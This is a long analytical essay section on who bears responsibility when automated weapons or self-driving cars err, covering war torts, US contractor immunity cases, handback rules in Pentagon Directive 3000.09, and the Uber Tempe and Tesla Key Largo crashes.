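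### The state and "war torts"

A state can be held responsible without any individual being found guilty. It answers for the conduct of its armed forces and must make reparation if that conduct violates international law. For an attack like the one on Minab, the main duty is to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is lawful. Outdated intelligence and a missing check could breach that duty even if everyone involved acted in good faith. But the duty requires diligence rather than perfection. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war holds that mistakes in conducting an attack do not by themselves violate it.

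Civilians have no individual remedy under international law, so they depend on their government to pursue the claim or on the attacking state to volunteer compensation. The United States often pays without admitting fault. It paid the estates of passengers killed by the Vincennes but, as a judge in the families' lawsuit remarked, pointedly acknowledged no wrongdoing. Iran also took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled that case in 1996. These routes offer little to the families of friendly fire victims, because a force that kills its own troops by mistake has not usually violated the law of war.

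Crootof proposes adding a law of "war torts" to the law of war crimes. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. She points out that modern tort law developed in response to the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured many people whom nobody had meant to hurt, and she argues that autonomous weapons call for something similar between states. Her 2016 article argues that states should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for serious violations of the law of war by these weapons. Her later article *War Torts* (2022) extends the idea to unintended, lawful harm, for which nobody is currently liable.

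The proposal would relieve some of the pressure on operators. Families could receive compensation without anyone proving that an operator had done wrong, and they could still receive it if an inquiry found a design fault. The wider version is also harder to evade. If liability applied only to weapons that choose targets independently, a state could avoid it by having a soldier approve every target, however little time the soldier had to decide.

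Persuading states to agree is the main difficulty. Crootof herself notes that governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, and that few have entered into force. States that expect to fight wars have even less reason to sign. Compensation might also fail to change how armed forces behave if it comes out of a general budget and the officials who bought the weapon never notice.

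### Suing the manufacturer

American law gives weapons manufacturers two main defences. The first comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards and water pressure would hold it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeal court overturned the award.

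By five votes to four, the Supreme Court accepted that contractors could have a defence in such cases. A manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

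The majority reasoned that the government should decide how to trade safety against combat effectiveness when choosing a design. If juries could hold contractors liable for that decision, contractors would raise their prices and the government would end up paying. In dissent, Justice William Brennan objected that the government's approval might be just "a rubber stamp" from an official who had never noticed the defect. The court sent the case back because it was unclear whether the appeal court had decided facts that belonged to the jury.

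The reasoning is fair to a company that builds what the customer ordered and is honest about the risks. If an army insists on very broad criteria for recognising a missile, the army should answer for the result. But under the Feres doctrine, service members generally cannot sue the US government for injuries in the course of their duties. If both the company and the army know about a defect, the company is protected because it gave a warning, and the army is still protected by the Feres doctrine.

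*Boyle* may give less protection to the makers of machine learning systems. The majority gave the example of a government contract that specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not its construction. The manufacturer could add a safety feature without breaking the contract, so a state law requiring one would still apply. A contract that specifies how accurately a system must recognise aircraft, but leaves the software to the supplier, seems similar.

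The second defence, which does not depend on specifications, comes from the law that lets people sue the federal government. That law makes an exception for the "combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States for operating the Vincennes negligently, and several companies for defects in the design of Aegis. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that the case was too political for a court to hear, but held that the exception applied even though Congress had never declared war on Iran. It applied whether the crew had acted carefully or negligently.

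The court then extended this protection to the companies. It reasoned that the armed forces owe no duty of care to the people they fire at, so the suppliers of their weapons do not either. As a result, no judge considered whether the reused track number was a defect.

The court's reasons apply much better to the crew than to the companies. It did not want sailors to worry about lawsuits while making "life or death decisions in the midst of combat", and it thought few Americans would want to punish them for trying to save their own lives. The engineers who designed the Aegis displays were not in combat and had far longer than four minutes, but the rule protected them too.

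A year later, a trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, applied both defences in a case with American victims. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), the families of six Marines claimed that a manufacturing defect had made an American missile veer into their vehicle during the 1991 Gulf War. The judge dismissed the case. He thought fear of lawsuits would slow the delivery of weapons in wartime, and that the government could police its suppliers by cancelling contracts or prosecuting them.

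Some courts have not gone this far. The Congressional Research Service (2014) listed manufacturing defects among the questions *Boyle* left open, and its report *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* describes significant disagreement about how broadly the combatant activities exception applies. How far *Koohi* applies today also depends on *Hencely v. Fluor*, a later Supreme Court case about a soldier wounded when a contractor's employee set off a bomb at an American base in Afghanistan.

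### The widow's suit against Raytheon

In the suit over the F/A-18 shootdown, Akiko White, the pilot's widow, argued that Raytheon had known that Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft and had sold it anyway. The judge refused Raytheon's request to dismiss the case as a political question, and the two sides began to exchange evidence. Then the Secretary of the Army intervened to claim that information about Patriot's identification software and the battery's rules of engagement was a state secret.

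In *White v. Raytheon Company* (2008), Judge Richard Stearns of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts upheld the claim of secrecy and dismissed the suit. He accepted that public information could support a case against Raytheon, but saw no practical way for the company to defend itself without revealing secrets. He therefore never decided whether Patriot was defective or whether the contractor defence applied. White lost because the Army controlled the evidence, and the Army had its own reasons to avoid a trial.

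The judge did not rule on Raytheon's arguments. The company maintained that the Army had known about Patriot's limitations and deployed it anyway, and that operators could have prevented the accident by following procedure. It also listed seven acts or omissions that it said broke the link between any defect and the pilot's death. Two were that the tactical director and other Patriot personnel had apparently failed to call up more data on the track before firing and had not ordered the missiles to self-destruct in flight. Another was that White might not have switched on his IFF.

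The other four concerned the military as an institution. It had trained the crews inadequately, deployed the batteries in an untried arrangement and left the airspace unrestricted. It had also not connected Patriot to the rest of the air defence system, including a radar aircraft that was correctly tracking White's jet as friendly. Raytheon thus blamed commanders for at least as much as it blamed the crew. This only partly fits Elish's idea, because the company was trying to shift blame to its customer, of which the operators were just the most visible part.

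French law reached the manufacturer after Flight 447 because causing death through negligence is a crime in France, and companies can be convicted of it. The law of war crimes has no comparable charge, and the American decisions block the civil claims that might have been brought instead.

### Is disciplining the crew scapegoating?

For an American weapon, discipline may therefore be the only sanction left. Convenience explains much of this, even if nobody set out to protect the powerful. A commander already has authority over the crew, can act within weeks and needs no court. But the engineer works for a private company, and the official who approved the design may have retired. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls the importance of administrative accountability "overlooked". Such accountability is a reasonable remedy for a real lapse, such as failing to report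 a broken IFF set.

The American record does not show crews being punished often, as we would expect if armed forces routinely used discipline to protect everybody else. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries apparently escaped punishment, and according to Kumar, the Pentagon has disciplined personnel over strikes that harmed civilians in only a few cases. Because of these legal barriers, usually no one is punished. Iran, which imprisoned the launcher's commander after Flight 752, is closer to what the theory predicts.

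Whether a punishment is scapegoating depends on what it is for and what happens next. Reprimanding an operator for not knowing which mode their battery was in is proportionate to that failing, but it becomes scapegoating if it ends the inquiry into the software and the training.

An official finding against the crew can also help the manufacturer, even if no one is punished. In court, Raytheon supported its argument with the military's conclusions about what the Patriot operators should have done. Investigators may write "operator error" only to improve training, but the manufacturer can still use it as evidence that someone else caused the death.

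## Do handback requirements serve safety or legal cover?

Governments want people to supervise automated weapons so that someone can stop a mistake, but when no one does, the supervisors are the obvious people to blame. Raytheon could blame Patriot's operators in court because people were supervising the system. How much a human supervisor improves safety depends on how often they catch the machine's errors, and the rules leave that largely to whoever designs and tests the weapon.

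### What the rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012. The 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can also exercise this judgment beforehand, by deciding where, when and against what the weapon may fire, so the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Under its handback requirement, if a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator before it continues.

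Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Two of the exemptions depend on the operator. The first covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. The second covers weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed missile attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and can stop them. The second exemption is understandable, because armed forces have used such weapons for decades and aim them at objects, not people. But it makes an operator's presence a reason to waive review in the situation where the operator has the least time to react.

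The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this definition should explicitly cover the software that chooses targets and directs weapons, as well as the drones and missiles. Even then, the definition would still exclude a system like Maven as long as a person approved each target, however briefly they looked.

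In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). That put the deadline in early September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the annual reviews as a way to keep pace with advances in AI. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if the new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less room for judgment. He worried about friendly fire, including the possibility that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing it.

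Congress is moving towards more detailed rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. Under the draft, operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop its action, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The weapon must also give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon.

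Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive published in November 2024, covers all military AI. It builds on principles that require clear human responsibility for a system and defined means of human control throughout the system's life. For weapons that select and attack targets, British policy calls for "context-appropriate" human involvement. The 2025 drafts from the United Nations talks in Geneva similarly referred to context-appropriate human judgement and control. American delegates have long preferred "judgment" to "control", because a commander can exercise judgment before switching a weapon on, whereas control suggests somebody can still intervene afterwards. The Geneva group works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal, and its mandate ran up to a review conference in November 2026. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

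All these rules describe what an operator must be able to do, but not how many seconds the operator must be given to do it.

### Credit for operator action

Engineers give credit for operator action when they demand less assurance of a machine because they assume that a person will catch its errors. Suppose that a weapon's software would cause one wrong engagement in every 1,000, and that the buyer will accept no more than one in 10,000. If operators catch 90% of the errors, the combined rate is

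1/1,000 × (1 − 0.9) = 1/10,000

and the weapon passes. If they catch only 25%, as in the earlier example of a late handback, the rate is 7.5 in 10,000. The weapon is then seven and a half times as dangerous as its paperwork suggests. To meet the target with those operators, the software could make no more than one error in about 7,500 engagements.

Crediting operators with catching errors is tempting partly because it reduces the testing needed. As a rule of thumb, testers who see no errors in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. They would need about 30,000 faultless trials to show that the software met the target by itself, but only about 3,000 to show that it erred less than once in 1,000. Operators would then have to catch at least 90% of the software's errors. To be 95% confident that crews catch more than 90%, testers could show a wrongly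 labelled track to 29 crews, all of which would have to stop the shot. Those crew trials would cost much less than another 27,000 software trials, so there is little excuse for giving the credit without them.

A safety assessment would be misleading if it counted only the errors an operator catches and left out the operator's own mistakes. If the system makes ten errors in 10,000 engagements, an operator who catches nine of them but wrongly stops 1% of the correct shots will let through about 100 real threats. The operator's review could still be worthwhile if most of those threats would have missed or the crew could fire again.

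MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard (issued in 2012, amended in 2023), gives credit less visibly. Engineers can rarely estimate the probability of a software failure reliably, so the standard sorts software by how much control it has over a hazard, then sets how deeply they must analyse it. This table simplifies its four main control categories. Every level also requires safety-specific testing.

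| What the software does | What engineers must analyse if a failure could kill | What they must analyse if it could only injure seriously |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the hazard, with no chance for anyone to intervene | Requirements, architecture, design and code | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Controls the hazard, but leaves time for independent safeguards to intervene | Requirements, architecture, design and code | Requirements, architecture and design |
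| Issues commands that a person or another controller must complete, with redundant safeguards | Requirements, architecture and design | Requirements and architecture |
| Supplies information that influences an operator's decisions | Requirements and architecture | Nothing beyond the testing |

The standard is stricter than critics of human oversight might expect. When a failure could kill, the first two rows are the same, so having an operator on the loop with time to intervene does not reduce the analysis the software needs. If a person must complete the command, however, engineers can skip the analysis of the code.

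That is still a lot to skip if the person completing the command has only the software's information to go on. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado were in the loop, but almost everything on their screen came from the computer that had made the mistake. The standard requires safeguards in this category to be independent, so engineers who applied it strictly would not count an operator who relied entirely on the software. But a programme office may assume that any human operator is independent.

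Elish noticed a similar assumption in aviation, where an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. American guidance for certifying airliner autopilots has traditionally allowed a pilot in cruising flight three seconds to act after recognising a fault. That does not include the time needed to recognise the fault, and the crew of Flight 447 had still not recognised theirs after more than four minutes. An autopilot can therefore meet its specification and still hand the crew a problem they cannot solve in time, and investigators will then find that the pilot failed while the autopilot worked properly.

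### How an operator becomes cover

In the late 1980s, Congress barred the government from developing command systems for strategic missile defence that could open fire without "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Hawley writes that Patriot and similar systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a comparable requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used these systems. Officials and developers would confidently assert that a system met it, even if that meant little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

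Hawley concludes that an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. He is no longer sure what adequate training would be, because people are so bad at watching a machine for long periods and intervening at the right moment. This is one psychologist's testimony rather than a survey of weapons programmes, but few people have studied a weapon's crews for as long as he has.

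*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, helps explain how a requirement can become so empty. It lists roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they ask for a person in the loop. The person might correct the machine's errors, take over in an emergency, explain a decision, show respect for the people it affects, slow the process down, preserve a human job or take responsibility for the result. A person needs skill, time and information to catch a mislabelled aircraft, but none of these to take responsibility for the mistake. If a rule requires a person without specifying the role, an organisation can comply by filling the least demanding one.

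Crootof, Kaminski and Price also warn of what they call the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers worried about a machine's weaknesses add a person with the opposite strengths and expect to get the best of both. But the combination has its own problems, such as late handbacks, and pairing a fast machine with a thoughtful person can easily leave the person no time to think.

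In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that many military accidents often originate even earlier, in how armed forces acquire software, because developers get too little feedback from the people who will use it. The design decision was made years before the accident and the crew's mistake only minutes before, so the record tends to show crew error. Hawley calls the same process an "irreversible waterfall". The Pentagon fixes detailed requirements at the start and leaves most serious evaluation until the system is nearly complete, when there is seldom time or money to redesign it.

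The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain fits this account well. The ship was in busy waters near Singapore when its crew, using touch-screen controls, accidentally transferred steering from one console to another and thought they had lost it altogether. The ship turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died. The captain and a chief petty officer later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. American accident investigators criticised the Navy's training and oversight, and found that the design of the controls had made such mistakes more likely. The Navy then decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers. Both men may have deserved some punishment, but a court-martial could not address the decision to replace the throttles with a screen.

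A handback requirement can shift blame to the operator without anyone planning it. Officials fund an operator's position at the console, testers record that someone filled it, and after an accident an inquiry finds that the operator made a mistake. Each step can look reasonable to the people who take it, even though nobody has ever checked whether the operator could do the job.

If officials intended handback requirements as legal cover, that would leave different evidence, such as documents showing that they knew about a fault and let operators take the blame for it. The British Post Office scandal produced evidence much closer to this. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. In 2021, the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to disclose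 to defendants what it knew about the system's reliability. No court or inquiry has made a comparable finding about Patriot or Aegis.

American arms manufacturers also have less need for an operator to blame than carmakers do, because contractor immunity already blocks many lawsuits against them. The officials who buy, test and deploy a weapon have a stronger motive to blame the crew, since an inquiry that stops there never reaches them. But that doesn't prove anyone acted on the motive, and the Army in Hawley's account seems more complacent than dishonest. If he is right, punishing dishonest officials would not solve much. Somebody would have to measure what the operator contributes, because even honest officials tend to assume they already know.

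A remedy can also demand more of the operator without making the job more feasible. American regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a role, and concluded that its design did not keep drivers engaged enough. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update. As Kahn and colleagues explain, the update made warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver and suspended the feature for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update came with no training. Four months later, the regulators opened an investigation into whether it had worked. More warnings may well prevent some crashes, but they also produce a longer record of a driver ignoring warnings.

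### What operators can contribute

Operators sometimes catch a machine's errors. The officers of the USS Sides recognised that Flight 655 was not behaving like a fighter, and two Patriot batteries in 2003 reportedly held their fire at false missile tracks. In the best-known case, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty in September 1983 when an early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. A real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, the system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch.

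Petrov had minutes to decide, reasons to doubt the machine and another source to compare it with. Most crews who wrongly fired lacked at least one of these. Successes like Petrov's seldom become public, but the Senate committee's draft bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

People may also understand a situation in ways that a machine does not. Ramos (2026) argues this from his own mistake in *We Shot the Wrong People*. He was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. He authorised his men to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software could have helped by pointing out contradictions between the reports, but he would not let it make the decision. A soldier in a ruined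 street has to judge whether a child crouching by the road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Ramos believes software that compares pixels with learned patterns cannot make that judgement, however much data it has.

His story doesn't fit his conclusion well. A person with a lot of context still got it wrong because all his sources agreed, much as the reports from two Patriot batteries agreed before the F/A-18 was lost. The story better supports giving whoever decides, human or machine, a source that could contradict the others.

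Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over the open ocean, where there is less to confuse a sensor. An operator can still be useful in air defence there, because physical clutter was not why Patriot and Aegis shot at the wrong aircraft. They did so in airspace shared with friendly or civilian aircraft, where a person can have information that the weapon lacks, such as when strike aircraft are due back or what a neighbouring ship has just reported. The watch on the Gettysburg needed this kind of information, and some of its members did not have it.

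### Two services, two approaches

Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis. Like Patriot, Aegis can identify a track, classify it as a threat and fire unless a person halts the engagement. Its crew can separately switch on several automatic identification functions. One sends IFF queries within a chosen area, another assigns identities to tracks, and a third removes false tracks caused by things like bad weather.

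The Army and the Navy prepared their crews differently for working with automation. The Army's 1984 guidance for Patriot was to avoid automatic engagement, but by 2002 its official guidance had made that mode the default. Army training emphasised drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, which they could do by hand even when the automatic functions were on. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might not be working. Kahn and colleagues conclude that these choices biased Army crews towards trusting the machine and Navy crews towards trusting their own judgement.

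This is good evidence that an operator's usefulness depends on the organisation as well as the weapon, but it does not show that the Navy's approach is safer. The Vincennes was an Aegis ship, and its crew killed 290 people after disregarding correct information from the system. The Navy taught its crews to doubt their equipment, but the 1991 manual also told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get a correct IFF reply, so in a hurry that doubt still led them to fire. The Gettysburg's crew later made a mistake closer to that of the Patriot crews. There have been too few accidents, and the threats have been too different, to calculate which service's approach prevents more of them.

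Hawley does not want to remove either the automation or the crew. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on approving or closely checking every shot may be overwhelmed, so too little trust in the machine can be as dangerous as too much. He sets three conditions for using such weapons prudently:

- Everyone involved accepts that the system makes mistakes. Crews build up trust through experience and learn in which situations it deserves more scrutiny.
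- Crews become experts by working through difficult cases, instead of repeating drills until they are certified.
- Developers try out prototypes with skilled users early enough to change the design.

By his account, the Army met none of these conditions before 2003 and had only partly corrected the problems by 2017. The first two are expensive because experts take years to train, but a government has to pay for expert operators if it wants them to improve safety.

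### When there is no safe state

A car that detects a fault can stop at the roadside, a safe state in which it can wait without causing harm. If cars could always do this, they would hardly need a fallback operator. A ship under missile attack has no safe state. It can hold its fire, but 37 sailors died on the Stark after its captain did so. This is the strongest reason to think that handback requirements in weapons are more than legal cover. When both firing and waiting can kill, asking a person may be the best of several bad options, even if the person has to decide quickly.

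Designers must still decide what happens if the person does not answer, and the better default depends on what else is in the sky. Suppose that an attack which gets through would kill 37 people, and that an interceptor always destroys its target. If the object might instead be a harmless aircraft with *N* people on board, firing costs fewer lives on average when the probability of an attack is above

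*N* / (*N* + 37)

That is about 5% for a two-seat jet and about 89% for an airliner with 290 people. A real commander would also consider the loss of the ship and the risk of starting a war, but no single default could suit both cases. A crew near a civilian air route needs much better evidence before letting a weapon fire by itself than a crew in an area that only military aircraft use.

Commanders can make this decision before a watch begins, when they have hours to think about it. They can close an air route, keep the weapon in semi-automatic mode until a large attack starts, or restrict automatic fire to objects that move faster than any aircraft. Each of these measures leaves the operator with fewer decisions to make in the last 15 seconds.

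### Five tests

A handback requirement can make a weapon safer and still give its makers and commanders someone to blame. Five tests help show how much safety the requirement provides, and an armed force can apply all of them before the weapon has fired at anyone.

1. **Did someone set the time limit by measuring crews?** The measurement should start at the alert, follow a long and uneventful watch, and include the slower crews as well as the average. Nuclear regulators in the United States already expect something similar. When the owner of a power plant wants credit for a manual action, it has to show that the time available exceeds the time the operators need, with a margin, and then confirm this with real crews in a simulator. A battle is less predictable than a reactor fault, which is a reason for a larger margin. If the weapon can't provide enough time, nobody should count the operator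 as a safeguard.

2. **Were the trials unscripted?** Hawley reports that crews testing new Patriot software were especially prone to mistakes like those of 2003 when events departed from the script and they met situations they had not trained for. The crews should not know which tracks the system will mislabel, or whether it will mislabel any. Someone other than the programme office should design the trials. The Senate committee's draft would have the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's latest budget request, as Liang notes, would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

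3. **Does the operator have information that the machine lacks?** Testers can check this by mixing correct labels with wrong ones. If crews reject both at the same rate, they are adding nothing but delay. A voice link to a headquarters with a wider view of the airspace might be worth more than a better display of the weapon's own data. The operator also needs time to use the link, so testers should measure both together.

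4. **Is the result tolerable if the operator does nothing?** In Iraq in 2003, friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, so firing by default suited the traffic badly. It might have suited a massed attack in closed airspace. Whoever chooses the default should record the choice and the reasons for it, so that a later inquiry can examine that decision along with the operator's.

5. **Has the weapon received only the credit its operators earned?** Engineers should first assess the weapon as though nobody were at the console, then add whatever the crews achieved in the trials. If the crews caught 25% of the errors, the assessment should use 25%. The same principle could apply to Directive 3000.09, under which the operator of a defensive weapon helps it to avoid senior review. Officials could keep that exemption for weapons whose crews have shown that they can stop a wrong shot in time,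 and review the others as if they had no operator.

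## What rules would match blame to control?

Testing a weapon's crews can show in advance how much they can do, but it doesn't settle who should be held responsible for a wrong shot when the machine hands back control too late. Courts and lawmakers have had to decide a similar question for automated cars, because car accidents happen in public and victims can sue.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal investigators' report, reconstructs the last seconds:

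| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in its path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
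| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their safety drivers had occasionally met such pedestrians. The one-second delay was meant to keep the car from reacting violently to false alarms. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not merely to make one less severe. According to Volvo's simulations, the Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash or reduced its force, but Uber had disabled it in case the two radar systems interfered with each other.

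If the alert counts as the handback, Vasquez had 0.2 seconds to take over, less than a third of the fastest average takeover time in any driving experiment that Zhang and colleagues reviewed. But her job was to watch the road even before the alert. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and concluded that this would probably have been enough. Two seconds may seem too short, since drivers take 2.72 seconds on average even after an alert, but braking late would still have made the impact less severe. Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

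Uber had relied on Vasquez to catch the software's errors without checking whether she was doing so. Five months earlier, it had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. The investigators named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. But their chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the failures of both the machine and the driver as symptoms of an ineffective safety culture, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*.

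The criminal case concerned only the driver. A prosecutor from a neighbouring county reviewed the evidence because the local office had worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. Local prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

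NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the hearing Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone, and that a crash had become inevitable once Uber sent her out without a colleague. Both arguments had merit, because Vasquez controlled where she looked, but Uber controlled the braking and the staffing, and it changed both after the crash. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and stopped testing in Arizona, as Fortune (2019) reported, but only Vasquez was convicted.

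### A Florida jury divides the fault

A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

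Autopilot had not prompted McGee to take over, so this was not a handback. He was on the loop but had stopped watching. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot in that area, used a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups reply that none of this was standard in 2019, that braking for hazards beside the road could cause rear-end collisions, and that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator.

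The judge, Beth Bloom, had allowed the trial even though McGee admitted he was not driving safely. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she gave weight to his testimony that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also thought drivers might struggle to find the warnings in a manual on the car's touchscreen. In 1962, a warning in a manual had been enough to protect Bendix, the autopilot manufacturer.

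Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Tesla appealed. The appeal was still pending in July, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

If the verdict stands, it will show that a jury can blame a careless driver for most of a crash and still hold the manufacturer liable. Awad and colleagues had feared that juries would let carmakers off too lightly. But this is only one case, and its victims were bystanders. Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Verdicts also come years after the design decisions, and an engineer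 can't learn from them how many seconds of warning to give.

### Rules with a transition period

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility before any crash happens. While an authorised car is driving itself, prosecutors cannot charge the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, over the way it drives. If the car needs the person to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and must keep driving safely until a transition period ends. After that, the person is responsible as a driver, whether or not they have taken the wheel. The car must still be able to deal safely with a person who doesn't respond, for example by stopping.

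The Act also makes the authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, answerable while the user is protected. Regulators can fine this entity or withdraw its authorisation. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer pays the victims first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. Crootof's proposal for war torts would similarly compensate victims without making them prove who was to blame.

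The Act does not set the length of the transition period, which depends on detailed regulations. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so as of 2026 no court has tested the immunity.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, specifies how long a car must give the driver to take over. It took effect in January 2021 for motorway speeds up to 60 km/h and was extended in 2023 to speeds up to 130 km/h. After asking the driver to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, and it must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If a collision is imminent, the car has to react without waiting for the driver. An Uber car built to this rule could not have left the emergency to Vasquez. The regulation governs the approval of cars, so each country's own law still decides whether the driver is liable.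 The United States does not apply the regulation.

Ten seconds falls within the 5 to 15 seconds that researchers recommend. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed more than 20 seconds, but the regulation can still work with slow drivers because a car that gets no response can stop.

### Protecting the crew during a takeover

An armed force could adopt a similar rule for weapons. It would measure how long trained crews need to decide, then promise not to discipline an operator for a wrong decision if the weapon had allowed less time. If the threshold were the time in which 90% of operators reach a decision, it would be about 42 seconds on the earlier illustrative curve, which has a median of 20 seconds. The force could still discipline an operator for a careless decision if the weapon had allowed 45 seconds, but not if it had allowed 15.

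The British immunity is fair to other road users because the car keeps driving safely during the transition. A weapon that has mistaken an airliner for a missile can't operate safely while it hands back control, and it has no safe state to fall back on. Protecting the crew from blame would therefore not prevent the accident, and it would leave a responsibility gap unless somebody else had to answer for the late handback.

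The protection should cover crews who hold their fire as well as crews who shoot. Otherwise it would reinforce the lesson of the Stark and give crews another reason to fire when in doubt.

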